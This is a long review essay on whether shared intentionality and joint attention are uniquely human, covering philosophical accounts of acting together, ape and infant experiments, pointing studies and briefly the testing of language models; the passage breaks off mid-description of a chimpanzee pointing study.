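# Whether shared intentionality and social cognition are uniquely human, and what that would mean for machines that interact with people

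## The claim and how it is tested

Shared intentionality is the ability and the motive to share goals, attention and knowledge with others and to act together on them. Two people carrying a table downstairs rely on it. Psychologists disagree about whether any animal besides humans has it. The dispute now matters outside psychology because people talk and work every day with computer systems that behave in some ways like partners.

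In the encyclopedia entry *Shared Intentionality* (2025), the psychologist Michael Tomasello makes the strongest recent version of the claim, that "humans (and only humans)" form joint agencies and collective agencies. He defines an agent, in *Agency and Intentionality* (2025), as an organism that pursues goals, decides how to pursue them in the current situation, and monitors how well it is doing. A joint agency is two or more such agents working as one. Each partner must have the goal that they act together, and they must know together that they each have it. Each has their own role and point of view. Partners may also make a commitment, in which one proposes and the other agrees. Either may then rebuke the other for shirking or for keeping more than a fair share.

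A collective agency operates across a group whose members may be strangers to one another, and it relies on conventions, norms and institutions. Tomasello calls the capacity for small-scale agency joint intentionality and the capacity for group agency collective intentionality. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, drawing on Tomasello's work, reports that children show joint intentionality at about nine months and collective intentionality at about three years. Li, Grueneisen and Tomasello (2026), in *Evolutionary foundations of social identity*, describe how the parts of joint intentionality scale up into those of collective intentionality. A commitment between two partners becomes a social norm, and helping a partner becomes favouring one's own group. Knowledge that two partners share from their own dealings becomes knowledge shared by everybody in their culture,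 and guilt about one's own actions extends to the actions of the group.

Tomasello acknowledges in the encyclopedia entry that other researchers dispute the claim, arguing that great apes, especially chimpanzees and orangutans, may also make joint commitments, attend to things jointly and create norms. He replies that it would then be unclear why apes have not produced human-like artifacts and practices. This reply works only if shared intentionality is more or less sufficient to produce such things, and a critic could reject that assumption.

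### Understanding intentions and sharing them

The word "intentionality" misleads most newcomers because philosophers call any mental state intentional if it is about something. *The Ontogeny of Social Ontology* (Rakoczy and Tomasello, 2007) gives the example of Jack, who believes that Mary loves him, and Mary, who hopes that he does. The belief and the hope are both intentional states, but neither is an intention in the everyday sense of a plan someone has settled on to reach a goal. Such intentions are only one kind of intentional state. When Jack and Mary go dancing together, each intends that "we dance together", which is more than intending to dance.

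Much of the debate depends on the distinction between understanding another's intentions and sharing them. Understanding intentions means working out what somebody is trying to do and what they can see, and predicting their behaviour from it. A chimpanzee competing for a banana gains a great deal from understanding its rival, but neither animal wants the two of them to get the banana together. Two people share an intention when they work together to open a stuck box, one holding it steady while the other cuts. Each wants the box open, wants them to open it together, and wants the partner to want this too. Each also keeps both roles in mind, so the one holding the box could take over the cutting. An animal might be very good at understanding others' intentions but have no interest in sharing them.

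### From Sarah to the 2005 theory

The first experiments tested the ability to understand others. Premack and Woodruff (1978) asked whether the chimpanzee has a "theory of mind", meaning that it attributes mental states to itself and to others. They called this a theory because mental states are not directly observable and inferring them can help predict behaviour. Their subject, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee named Sarah, watched short videos of a human actor struggling to reach bananas and then chose between two photographs, one of which showed the solution. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. All three errors were on the problem in which the actor had to unload heavy blocks from a box before moving it.

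Premack and Woodruff thought that Sarah had understood what the actor wanted and knew. They granted that the experiment could not settle this, because she might have been completing a familiar sequence of events or choosing what she would have done in the actor's place. Later experiments on animal minds face versions of the same problem.

Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, concluded that twenty years of primate research had made no substantial progress. A decade later, Call and Tomasello (2008) judged that there was solid evidence that chimpanzees understand the goals, intentions, perceptions and knowledge of others. They found no evidence that chimpanzees understand false beliefs, which would mean expecting someone to act on a mistaken belief.

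Philosophers had meanwhile asked what it takes for people to do something together, beyond each doing a part. Kern and Moll (2017) set out the main answers. Michael Bratman explains it by the individual's capacity to plan and coordinate with others, while John Searle posits a "we-intention" that does not reduce to individual intentions. Tomasello combines a motive to share experience with recursive mind-reading, the ability to think about what you think about what I think.

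Tomasello and Rakoczy (2003), in *What makes human cognition unique*, joined the two lines of work. The common view at the time was that the theory of mind of four-year-olds, who understand beliefs, sets humans apart. Tomasello and Rakoczy argued that this comes second. At about one year, children already understand other people as intentional agents, and this lets them learn from others culturally and share intentions with them. At about four they come to understand beliefs and to take part in collective intentionality, without which money and marriage make no sense. (Readers of the older papers should watch the vocabulary. In 2003 "shared intentionality" meant collaboration with particular partners, here and now, which Tomasello later called joint intentionality. By 2007 Rakoczy and Tomasello were using "shared" and "collective" interchangeably.)

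Two years after the 2003 paper, Tomasello and four colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology in Leipzig revised their account of how humans differ from apes. New experiments had persuaded them that apes understand the basics of intentional action, namely that others have goals, persist in them after failure, and act on what they see. They still saw no evidence that apes understand how an actor chooses one plan over another for a reason, though nobody had yet tested this well. They argued more firmly that apes lack the motive to share experiences and activities with one another and do not form joint goals with coordinated roles.

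On this theory, human infants' understanding of others develops together with their sharing. Young infants recognise others as living beings and exchange emotions with them. Nine-month-olds see that others pursue goals, and begin to share goals. By about fourteen months, they understand that people choose plans, and can form joint intentions in which each partner has a role. Tomasello (2007) concluded that humans differ from other apes in learning through other people and collaborating with them, not in having more individual brainpower.

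The theory's proponents revised it when the evidence changed, which counts in its favor. But better experiments have moved the boundary before, so there is reason to be cautious about where the theory draws it now.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as collective intentionality. Searle credits many social animals with it, including hyenas hunting together and birds building a nest. Rakoczy and Tomasello reply that he has the facts about the animals wrong and that these are cases of complex coordination. In a later handbook chapter, Rakoczy describes the split as one between liberal accounts, which set a low bar for collective intentionality, and more cautious accounts, which set a considerably higher one. Two observers who set different bars can agree on every movement in a hunt and still disagree about whether the hunters shared an intention.

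### How researchers gather the evidence

Apes and young infants cannot say what they intend, so researchers need behaviour that distinguishes acting together from merely acting side by side. Rakoczy and Tomasello derive two such signs from Bratman's account. If two individuals share a goal and one stops, the other should be displeased and try to bring the partner back. If each understands both roles, they should be able to swap roles.

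The interrupted game tests for the first of these signs. An experimenter plays with a child or an ape, stops at a moment fixed in advance, and records whether the subject gestures to the experimenter, offers the toy, carries on alone or leaves. In early comparisons of this kind, children tried to re-engage the adult and chimpanzees did not. *Potential evidence of reengagement attempts following interruptions of a triadic social game*, published in 2025, reported possible attempts by bonobos and chimpanzees. It also notes a debate over whether behavioural markers can stand for mental constructs at all. For example, a child who hands the ball back may feel that the adult owes her a turn, or she may just want the game to go on.

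Other studies give apes and children matched tasks, such as finding a hidden reward after a person has pointed to it, and compare how often each group succeeds. The match is only approximate, because the reward is usually food for the apes and a toy for the children, and the apparatus and instructions often differ as well.

Looking measures are less demanding for the subject because they require no speech and hardly any cooperation. In a looking-time study, an infant sees the same event repeatedly until it loses interest, and then sees a changed version. If it looks longer, it has noticed the change. Eye-tracking equipment records where on a screen the subject is looking, and a glance made before an actor moves shows where the subject expects the actor to go. Kano et al. (2019) used eye tracking with apes that had learned from their own experience whether a barrier was opaque. The apes then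 watched a film in which an actor went behind the barrier while somebody moved an object and took it away. Only apes that had experienced the barrier as opaque looked to where the actor would mistakenly search. But the viewer of a film has nobody to act with, so the results are relevant to understanding other minds but provide little evidence about shared intentionality.

Field observation shows what apes do with each other when nobody has set them a problem, but the observer cannot interrupt them to see how they respond. Some primatologists describe chimpanzees that hunt monkeys as taking different roles. Others think each hunter does what is best for itself at each moment of the chase. Both explanations predict much the same movements, so more observation may not settle which is right.

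### Few animals, unusual lives

Most of these studies involve very few animals. *Primate cognition in zoos* (McEwen, Warren and colleagues, 2022) reviews 1,119 articles on primate cognition published in twelve journals over fifteen years. The median sample at a single site was 8 animals in research centres, 9 in zoos, 16 in sanctuaries and 17 in the field. One zoo, in Leipzig, accounted for 95 of the 270 articles based on zoo research. Its apes live beside a research centre affiliated with the Max Planck institute where Tomasello and colleagues developed the 2005 theory. Captive primates also often take part in many studies over a lifetime, and this history can affect how they perform (Altschul, Beran and colleagues, 2019, *Establishing an infrastructure for collaboration in primate cognition research*).

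Small samples are a particular problem for a claim that apes *never* do something. One well-known comparison of collaboration tested 32 toddlers and 3 chimpanzees. If a third of all chimpanzees would try to re-engage a partner who had stopped playing, a random sample of three would still include none of them about 30 percent of the time (2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3). Positive results from a handful of animals need repeating too, and *Replications in Comparative Cognition* warns against drawing evolutionary conclusions from single studies with small samples. Altschul and colleagues showed that pooling animals across sites is feasible by testing 176 primates of 12 species at 11 sites. However, they tested short-term memory, which is much easier to standardise than a social game.

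In *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017) make a more damaging criticism. They examined nine published comparisons of children and apes and concluded that nobody can tell whether evolution or something else that differed between the groups produced the results. The children outperformed the apes in all but one comparison, where the researchers read the apes' better score as a sign of poorer understanding. In all nine, the apes sat in cages and the children did not. The apes also mostly lacked the children's daily experience of human gestures, and the researchers recruited and tested the two groups differently. The groups' ages overlapped in only one comparison, and another compared one-year-old infants with apes whose average age was 19.

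This criticism of the inference seems right, but it does not show that apes would do as well as children under equal conditions. Some of the differences in how apes and children are tested and raised are nearly impossible to remove, because adult chimpanzees are dangerous to test without a barrier and no one is allowed to raise a child the way zoos raise apes.

Captivity can bias the results in either direction. Kalan and Tennie (2026), in *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars*, note that many captive apes lost their mothers early, through capture or illegal trade, and that such losses can affect social and cognitive development. But contact with humans often seems to improve social learning. Kalan and Tennie advise against treating the performance of deprived or traumatised apes as the upper limit for the species. They also do not regard wild apes as an untouched baseline, since hunting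 and disease leave orphans in the forest too, and habituation to observers can change behaviour.

The human experimenter also complicates these studies, because a child meets an adult of its own species, while an ape usually meets a member of another species through mesh or plexiglass. This can hide apes' abilities or draw out behaviour they do not otherwise show. Captive chimpanzees often stretch an arm towards food so that a human will hand it over, yet in 2007 Rakoczy and Tomasello knew of no reliable observation of one ape pointing for another.

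### Why language models now take the same tests

Researchers now give some of these tests to language models. A language model is an AI system that developers train on large amounts of text to estimate how likely each possible next word or piece of a word is. It writes by picking one piece after another, and developers usually train it further to converse and carry out tasks. A standard false-belief task for children is a short story with a question at the end, so a researcher can type it in. Researchers also have a practical reason to run such tests, since a system that keeps track of what people know and want should be more useful to them. *The SocialAI school* adopts Tomasello's theory as a framework for building artificial agents, and Tomasello, in *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents* (2025), suggests that AI research could learn from the way agency evolved. But prior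 exposure is a bigger problem with language models than it was with Sarah, who had watched a good deal of commercial television before her test. A model's training text may include the test itself and published discussion of the right answer. A correct answer about a character in a story is also at best evidence of understanding, not of sharing. Results date quickly too, because developers keep replacing the models that researchers have tested.

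This leaves several questions. What makes an action shared, and would the same standard work for infants, apes and machines? Do apes ever attend to something together with a partner, or feel committed to a partner? How much do apes and human infants understand about other minds, and does the evidence show a capacity that only humans have? Which parts of that capacity do language models and robots already show, and which could engineers build into them? Could a person and a machine ever intend to do something together the way Jack and Mary intend to dance?

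## What makes an action shared

Two people walk down Fifth Avenue together, and a stranger happens to walk beside them at the same speed. All three adjust their pace and avoid bumping into each other, so a film might not show which two are together. Bratman (2008), in *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, adapts this case from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert to ask what the pair share that neither shares with the stranger.

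Coordination alone doesn't make an action shared. In *Three strategies for shared intention*, Butterfill (2025) imagines two unsociable people washing dishes side by side in a cramped kitchen. They have to time their movements closely and may politely work around each other, yet they are not washing up together. Nor is it enough for each to know what the other is doing and respond in whatever way suits them best. The stranger on Fifth Avenue might do that while looking for a chance to hold the couple up.

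Most philosophers think an action is shared because of what the people involved intend. They disagree about whether acting together takes a special kind of intention or only ordinary intentions connected in the right way.

### Searle's we-intention

In *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior*, Ludwig (2007) quotes at length John Searle's best-known example, in which people scattered across a park run to a shelter in the middle when it starts to rain. If the same people were dancers whose choreography had them all converge on the shelter, their movements could be identical. But each dancer would be running as part of something that "we" are doing, whereas the people escaping the rain would each run regardless of what the others did.

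Searle's *Collective Intentions and Actions* (1990) treats the "we-intention" as primitive. No set of individual intentions adds up to one, even when combined with beliefs about other people's intentions. But Searle does not believe in group minds, and he places the we-intention in the head of each individual. Someone who mistakenly thinks he is helping another person push a stalled car still has a we-intention, even if the other person is only stretching his calves.

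Searle's main argument is against a definition that Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller proposed in 1988. On their view, roughly, a member of a group has the right intention if she intends to do her part, believes that the conditions for success hold, and believes that the members mutually believe this. Searle imagines a graduating class at a business school who have all learned from Adam Smith that selfishness benefits humanity through an invisible hand. Each graduate intends to pursue his own interests and thereby do his part in helping humanity. The graduates seem to fit the definition, but they are not acting together, because they are not cooperating with each other. Requiring each member to intend her part in a *shared* activity would not repair the definition, since shared activity is what the definition should explain.

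The example counts against the 1988 definition, but it doesn't show that every definition built from ordinary intentions must fail. Searle's own account is also incomplete, because he does not explain how we-intentions have to fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* points out that one person may we-intend an afternoon at the beach while the other we-intends a day's work in the library, so that both have we-intentions without sharing one.

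### Bratman's interlocking intentions

Michael Bratman begins with how one person plans. If I intend to visit my sister in Boston next month, I have to find a way of getting there, and I can't also buy a ticket to Paris for the same days. I can leave the route from the airport until later. Unlike a wish or an expectation, an intention puts this rational pressure on a person. Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, argues that the same pressures, applied to intentions about what *we* do, are enough for people to act together. He claims only that his conditions are sufficient, so there may be other ways of acting together.

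He has divided the conditions up differently over the years, into three in 1993, seven in 2008 and five in 2022. Suppose that Sue and Jake are painting a house together. The conditions then come to this:

1. **Each intends that they paint the house.** Sue aims at the whole job and not just her own half. "They paint the house" has a neutral sense here, which would also cover two strangers who each happened to paint half, so the definition does not assume what it is trying to explain.
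2. **The intentions interlock.** Sue intends that they paint it partly by way of Jake's intention that they do, and he intends the same about hers.
3. **Each intends that their subplans mesh.** Sue may plan to do the windows and Jake the walls, as long as they can carry out both plans. Their reasons can differ completely. Jake may want to sell the house and Sue may just like painting.
4. **Each is responsive to the other** in planning and in action, in ways that serve the job. When Jake finds a wet wall, Sue changes the order of work.
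5. **Each intention persists only if the other does**, other things being equal. If Jake loses interest, Sue drops the plan or makes a new one to paint alone.
6. **All this is common knowledge** between them.

Willingness to help follows from these conditions. Sue intends for Jake to paint too, so she has reason to help make that possible. If he can't reach the gutter, for example, she should hold the ladder.

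The fifth condition also answers an objection from the philosopher David Velleman. He argues that to intend something is to settle that it will happen, but Sue cannot settle whether they paint the house if Jake has a say in it. Bratman replies that if Sue knows Jake will keep his intention as long as she keeps hers, she can be confident that her intention will lead to their painting the house, and Jake can be confident of the same about his. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to intending to work on a tan because one can predict sunshine, and raises the worry that predicting a partner this way may be incompatible with acting *with* them.

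### What each condition does

Without the first condition, Jake is in the stranger's position. He expects Sue to paint the front while he paints the back, but his plans give him no reason to lend her paint if she runs out.

The first condition is not enough by itself. In Bratman's example, two people each intend that they travel to Boston together, but each plans to do this by throwing the other into the trunk of a car. Neither plan depends on the other's intention. (The equivalent in the house-painting example would be Sue gripping Jake's wrist and moving the brush for him.) The trip would not be shared because the victim's intention would play no role in it. Force alone would not rule out shared action, since Bratman thinks people can act together even when one has coerced the other into taking part.

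Ludwig's *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality* gives the example of four neighbours around a courtyard. Each knows that the other three practise the national anthem at six with the windows open, and each intends to join in so that all four sing it together. None realises that the others have the same intention. They all sing together, but they don't do so together intentionally.

Without the requirement that their subplans mesh, Sue could intend to paint the whole house green while Jake intends to paint it purple. Or she could let him think they are using his purple and secretly swap the tins. The partners must also be disposed to resolve clashes between their plans, so it isn't enough for the plans to happen to be compatible.

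Responsiveness has to serve the joint end. Two soldiers fighting to the death respond closely to each other but have no joint end. If Sue and Jake were not responsive at all, each would carry on with their half of the original plan whatever problems the other ran into. Without the fifth condition, Sue might go on intending that they paint the house long after Jake had given up, and her intention would no longer have much influence on what happens. If each had all the right intentions but believed the other had not noticed them, they could not sit down and choose a colour together, and making plans of that kind is a large part of what shared intentions are for.

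Acting together may not require all of this. Ludwig argues that the participants' intentions make an action shared, and that interdependence and common knowledge only make the arrangement more stable. People in a desperate situation may form interlocking intentions with little confidence in one another, and if they succeed, they have surely acted together. Saboteurs who agree not to contact each other during a mission act together without responding to each other. Ludwig also thinks that the participants' plans need not mesh perfectly. Suppose Sue and Jake agree to paint half the house each, working clockwise from opposite sides, but misunderstand where Jake should start. If they finish anyway, they have still painted it together.

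Ludwig has no exact rule for how much people's plans can conflict before they no longer share an intention. He describes two mafiosi, each ordered by his boss to kidnap the other and drive him to New York. Each knows of the other's orders, and their plans fit together perfectly until they both arrive at the same deserted lot. They do not share an intention to go to New York, but Ludwig cannot say exactly what separates them from siblings who sometimes sabotage each other while doing a job together. He regards this as a matter of adjusting the account, which seems fair. According to Butterfill, nobody has published a successful counterexample to Bratman's conditions in three decades. Gilbert raises a different objection, that partners owe each other something that intentions alone cannot explain.

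### Common knowledge, level by level

Take some fact *p*, for example that Jake plans to paint on Saturday. Common knowledge of *p* between Sue and Jake comes in levels:

- Level 1: Sue knows *p*, and Jake knows *p*.
- Level 2: Sue knows that Jake knows *p*, and Jake knows that Sue knows *p*.
- Level 3: Sue knows that Jake knows that she knows *p*, and Jake knows that Sue knows that he knows *p*.

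And so on without end. If E(*p*) means "both know *p*", common knowledge requires E(*p*), E(E(*p*)), E(E(E(*p*))) and every further step to be true.

The higher levels can matter in practice. Suppose Sue overhears Jake telling a neighbour about Saturday. Jake sees her listening, but she doesn't notice that he has seen her. Both know the plan, and each knows that the other knows it. But Sue doesn't know that Jake knows that she knows, so level 3 fails. She may wait for him to ask while he assumes that she will turn up.

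Bratman requires only that the facts be out in the open, so that each partner is at least in a position to know what the other knows, and so on at each further level. This avoids the obvious objection that nobody works through an endless series of thoughts about thoughts. The standard explanation of how this is possible appeals to a public event. Suppose Sue suggests Saturday across the breakfast table and Jake nods. Neither could take part in this exchange without knowing that it had happened, and both know this about it. So both know that it happened, both know that both know, and either could repeat the step as often as they liked. They need to have in mind only the event and an understanding of how such events work, and from these they can derive any particular level if they ever need it.

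This deals with the endless regress, but anyone who takes even the second step still needs the idea that other people know things. Butterfill and Pacherie (2020), in *Towards a Blueprint for a Social Animal*, imagine creatures that lack this idea and ask how they could coordinate. In their example, a large pig, too dangerous for one hunter, makes a noise so loud that everyone nearby must have heard it. A creature that joins the attack only when the target is this conspicuous will usually find that others join too. The noise is a crude proxy for common knowledge, because it doesn't determine which pig to attack when there are two.

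### Does this ask too much of a toddler?

Tollefsen (2005), in *Let's pretend! Children and joint action*, objected that the standard accounts presuppose a robust theory of mind, which young children lack. Because young children still do things together, she revised Bratman's analysis to suit the abilities they have.

Psychologists dispute the age at which children understand intentions, but Butterfill (2012), in *Joint Action and Development*, gives a version of the objection that does not depend on it. Tomasello and his colleagues hold that children begin to act together at around their first birthday, and that doing so helps them come to understand minds. But on Bratman's account, partners have intentions about each other's intentions, and even about each other's subplans. A child who could form such intentions would already have much of the understanding that acting together was meant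 to give her. So these three claims cannot all be true: joint action fosters an understanding of minds, all joint action involves shared intention, and shared intentions serve to coordinate people's plans.

Bratman replies first that the complicated contents may be tacit. A child might think only "we do this" and still be disposed to keep track of what her partner is trying to do, and to react with a sort of "oh darn it!" when she fails to support it. He also replies that his conditions are only sufficient, so something simpler could play the same role in a child.

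The second reply helps only in some cases. Butterfill grants that people can often coordinate plans without thinking about each other's intentions, as colleagues do who always have lunch at the same place and time. But people can't rely on habit when the task is new or the partner is unfamiliar, and toddlers act together in both situations. The psychologist Malinda Carpenter instead argued in 2009 that toddlers do have the understanding they need, since one-year-olds already understand quite a bit about other people's goals and intentions, and about what knowledge they share with others.

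Butterfill's *Joint Action* collects experiments that give mixed evidence on how well young children coordinate with a partner. Warneken and Tomasello (2007) gave 14-month-olds a task in which one partner pushes up a cylinder and holds it there while the other takes out a toy. The infants could stand in the right place and take the toy, but when it was their turn to hold the cylinder, they kept dropping it just as their partner reached for the toy. Yet when the partner stopped playing, they tried to restart the game. Paulus and colleagues found that three- and five-year-olds planned ahead when they worked alone but did not take another person's actions into account, while seven-year-olds did. Warneken and colleagues (2014), however, found that three-year-olds can learn to allow for a partner under certain circumstances and that five-year-olds are already quite skilful at it.

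On balance, this evidence favours Butterfill. Children play together years before they are reliably good at coordinating plans, which is central to Bratman's account. The evidence is not decisive, because planning for two is harder than planning for one, even when both want the same thing. A child might share an intention with her partner and still fail these tasks because of the extra load.

### Less demanding accounts

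If toddlers don't meet Bratman's conditions, their tidying up toys with an adult needs another explanation. Butterfill suggests that they have shared goals, which consist in a pattern of goals and expectations and require no shared intention. *Shared Goals and Development* (2015) offers a counterexample to this account. Shared goals should enable partners to choose means suited to acting together rather than alone, and the example is meant to show that Butterfill's pattern is not enough for this.

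Butterfill and Pacherie describe creatures that manage with even less. They can recognise the goal of an action but have no notion of intentions. Two of them meet at a boulder that blocks the path and is too heavy for either to move alone. Both push, they fall into a rhythm of pushing and releasing, and eventually the boulder moves. Because the rhythm makes success more likely, their actions taken together are directed at moving the boulder, even if neither creature has any idea of a joint goal.

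Pacherie, in *Intentional joint agency*, proposes a "lite" form of shared intention based on team reasoning. Each partner thinks of herself as a member of a team, asks what would be best for the team, and intends to do her part of it. Butterfill and Sebanz (2011) explain in *Joint Action* that this requires her to recognise other agents and their goals but not to attribute knowledge or intentions to them. Oddly, it also means that two people could share an intention without knowing it, perhaps even while believing that they did not. Butterfill and Sebanz also describe the psychologist Celia Brownell's view that a two-year-old may understand how another person's actions affect the child's own goal without representing any other goal. On her view, children develop this understanding through long practice with adults who organise the game for them, for example by making them take turns.

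All these accounts make it easier to credit both small children and animals with joint action. In *Shared Agency without Shared Intention*, Asarnow asks about the social capacities of agents that do not form plans, among whom he counts small children and some nonhuman animals. Chimpanzees might well meet the boulder standard. Anyone who holds that one-year-old humans act together and chimpanzees do not therefore needs a standard stricter than the boulder standard but looser than Bratman's, and a reason to adopt it other than that it gives the desired result.

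### Tomasello's joint goal with individual roles

Tomasello's standard is a modified version of Bratman's. As *Minimal Cooperation and Shared Agency* (Fiebich) summarises it, two agents must share a goal to cooperate, they must act in accordance with and because of each other's sharing that goal, and all this must be common knowledge between them. The interlocking goals and the common knowledge come from Bratman. Tomasello's main change is to put less weight on intentions about subplans and more on individual roles. When Sue and Jake paint the house, each has the goal that they paint it together, has a role in the work, and understands the other's role.

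This makes the account much easier to test, because psychologists can observe role-swapping and re-engagement but not intentions about subplans. In 2008 Tomasello also called a joint commitment, along with a joint goal, indispensable to collaboration, whereas Bratman considers obligations between partners common but separable from the shared intention itself.

The revised account probably still demands too much of a one-year-old. Fiebich reports an objection from Glenda Satne and Alessandro Salice that common knowledge still requires a child to attribute mental states to herself and to others, and that the definition excludes the helping behaviour of infants who cannot yet talk. They propose that infants cooperate out of a sense of engagement and of belonging to a group, long before they can attribute mental states. To meet this objection, Tomasello needs a form of mutual awareness between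 partners that infants are capable of, and he proposes joint attention.

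## Joint attention and pointing

Joint attention occurs when two individuals attend to the same thing and both are aware that they are doing so together. Two examples from Scarafone (2024) show why the definition requires this awareness. In the first, two people watch the same cows from separate windows, and neither knows the other is there, so their attention is not joint. In the second, they stand in the pasture within sight of each other, separated by a pane of glass that both mistake for a one-way mirror. Each sees the other watching the cows but believes the other cannot see back. Each knows that they are both watching the cows, but neither knows that the other knows this, so their attention is still not joint.

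Many animals can do something simpler than joint attention. After a loud noise, a whole group of primates may look in the same direction. Many primates also follow gaze, looking where another is looking, sometimes even behind a barrier. Tomasello (2022), in *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans*, distinguishes both abilities from joint attention. An animal can follow another's gaze and learn what the other sees without the other noticing.

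### Four grades

Researchers have used the one term for several different things, which Siposova and Carpenter (2019), in *A new look at joint attention and common knowledge*, arrange in four grades. Suppose a heron lands on the lawn while Sue and Jake are painting their house. If Sue sees Jake watching it and he has no idea that she is looking, she is *monitoring* his attention. If each is aware of the heron and of the other's attention to it, they have *common attention*. In *mutual attention* they are also in direct contact, for example because their eyes meet, and each relates to the other as "you" instead of as "him" or "her". In *shared attention* they communicate about the heron, for which a raised eyebrow and a grin are enough. (Tomasello uses "mutual attention" differently, for eye contact that involves no outside object.)

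In Siposova and Carpenter's scheme, common knowledge does not make attention shared, no matter how many levels it has. Vincini (2023), in *Taking the mystery away from shared intentionality*, objects that they explain sharing partly by a special feeling they cannot describe further, and that they still require three levels of thoughts about thoughts.

Communication does make a practical difference, at least to older children. Siposova's *Attending and knowing together* reports experiments in which children aged five to seven had to decide whether to cooperate with a partner or play alone. If the partner gave them a communicative look while they were deciding, they expected her to cooperate and protested when she didn't. They did not treat a non-communicative look as a commitment.

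Some disputes about whether apes have joint attention depend on how strictly it is defined. Studies of children often count joint attention whenever a child looks back and forth between an object and an adult's face. Carpenter and Tomasello once used that criterion and found joint attention in chimpanzees and bonobos that people had raised and trained in language. Tomasello now considers the criterion very weak, because an infant or ape may look up only to check that the adult is still there or is not about to forbid the game. He requires each partner to know that the other is attending to the same thing, and that the other knows the same about them.

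### From nine to fourteen months

Infants become much more active in directing other people's attention around their first birthday. Tomasello and Carpenter wrote in a 2007 summary that infants hold up objects to show people by nine months and point by twelve months. At fourteen months, infants can use an adult's point to find a hidden toy.

At 14 months, infants can also use past experience to work out what somebody is attending to. Moll, Carpenter and Tomasello (2007) describe an experiment by Moll and colleagues (2006) in which an adult reacted excitedly towards an object. If the object was new to her, the infants took her to be excited about the object itself. If she already knew it, they looked around the room for something else. She looked in the same direction in both cases, so the infants needed more than her gaze to tell them apart. In related studies, infants only kept track of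 what an adult had experienced, or did so best, when they had been in joint attention with her. They did worse when they had merely watched her play or she had merely watched them.

Tomasello has described the start of joint attention as a revolution at nine months. Salter and Carpenter (2025), in *The Developmental Origins of Joint Attention*, found that it starts earlier and more gradually. They tested 25 infants in Scotland every month from six to ten months. An experimenter sat facing the infant, secretly set off flashing lights, a moving toy or a sound, and pretended not to notice. A look from the lights or toy to an adult's face counted as a "bid" for joint attention only if the infant also smiled, made another expression or vocalised about what was happening.

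Eleven of the 25 infants made at least one bid at six months. Eighteen had done so by seven months, 23 by eight months and all of them by nine. There was no jump in any month, though a sample this small could easily miss a slight one. Infants made more bids in these tests than in ordinary play with their mothers, which may be why earlier studies missed the early ones. Some of the scores are open to doubt, since two coders agreed on only 73 percent of them. Other researchers still put the usual start later, and *Developmental Trajectories of Joint Attention and Behavioral Request in Infancy* puts it at around 10 to 12 months.

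These results complicate Tomasello's account. Infants who try to share attention at six months seem to have some of the mutual awareness that his explanation of early cooperation requires. But Salter and Carpenter doubt that such young infants work out what others think about the infants' thoughts, and suggest that simpler abilities are enough. If human infants can share attention without that kind of reasoning, apes could too.

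### Three reasons to point

Psychologists distinguish three kinds of pointing. Imperative pointing is a request, as when an infant points at a biscuit to get it. Declarative pointing invites somebody to share interest in a thing, such as a dog across the street. Informative pointing gives somebody information they need, such as where they left their keys. The gesture can look the same in all three cases, so to tell them apart, experimenters vary the adult's response and watch whether the infant is satisfied.

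In 2004, Liszkowski and colleagues varied how an adult responded when 12-month-olds pointed at something. If the adult attended only to the object, or only to the infant, the infant kept pointing. The infants were content only when the adult found what they meant and shared their enthusiasm for it. An infant who wanted the object would have no reason to care about the adult's enthusiasm, and one who just wanted company should have been happy with the adult's full attention. Other experiments found that 12-month-olds also point to give people information they lack, even when the infants gain nothing from it.

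Young children want a shared understanding even when they are making a request. Tomasello describes a study in which a child asks for a toy horse and the adult replies, in effect, "you want the cow? Sorry, I can only give you the horse." The child gets the horse but quite often asks again, apparently to correct the misunderstanding. Halina and colleagues ran a somewhat similar test with chimpanzees and bonobos that pointed at food. In one condition a person looked at the food but did nothing, and in the other the person looked at the wrong object. The apes responded the same way to both. This suggests that they wanted the food and had no separate wish to be understood, although neither person helped them get it, which could also explain why their responses didn't differ.

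Apes use nearly all their gestures to request things. *Thirty years of great ape gestures* reports that requests made up about 96 to 98 percent of the signs that language-trained apes produced in the only two systematic studies. In the rest, the ape mostly seemed to be recognising something and producing the sign for it. Apes also fail to gesture when it would help a partner in a joint task, even though they will help the partner physically. (Bonobos will point out food to a person who does not know where it is, but the person then gives them the food.)

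Some apes that seem to point may be trying to reach the object. Van der Goot and colleagues put something desirable near a person but some distance from the chimpanzee or human infant being tested. The chimpanzees walked over to it and reached through the mesh, whereas the infants pointed from where they were. In the wild, high-ranking male chimpanzees scratch part of their body in an exaggerated way, apparently to show a grooming partner where to groom. If this reading is right, chimpanzees can direct each other's attention to a particular place, but the gesture is again a request.

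### The object-choice task

In the object-choice task, an experimenter hides a reward in one of two containers and points to the correct one. Infants chose correctly 64 percent of the time at 14 months and 77 percent at 18 months (guessing would give 50 percent). Apes in most studies have done no better than guessing, although they readily look where the finger is pointing. Tomasello's explanation is that apes don't infer why the experimenter is pointing, which would require thinking something like "he intends that I know where the food is". In his account, unless the ape and the experimenter share an understanding that they are playing a finding game, the point only draws the ape's attention to a container.

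A 2004 experiment by Hare and Tomasello supports this explanation. The experimenter first competed with each ape for food and then tried to reach the right container through a hole too small for his arm. His outstretched arm looked much like a point, and the apes now chose correctly. They seem to have understood what a rival was trying to get, but not that a helpful person was trying to tell them something.

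Apes that choose correctly when a person points may be using a simpler cue. *The linguistic roots of natural pedagogy* describes an experiment in which seven chimpanzees learned over many trials to choose the box that a person pointed to. When the person's finger was farther from the box, five of the seven did no better than chance. When the person sat closer to the wrong box while pointing to the right one, all seven chose the wrong one. Three-year-old children were correct from the first trial. The chimpanzees had apparently learned to pick whichever box was nearest to the person or the hand.

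Melis, Rossano and colleagues (2026), in *Chimpanzees follow human pointing when attention is engaged*, proposed a different reason for the failures. A chimpanzee searching for food may pay little attention to people unless they are competitors, so it may never notice the pointing. The researchers tested nine chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda with two boxes 150 centimetres apart. One box held tools that the chimpanzee needed to get grapes with a human partner, and the chimpanzee had a key that would open only one of the boxes. The experimenter squatted midway between the boxes and pointed with an arm across the body, so the hand was not much closer to the box with the tools.

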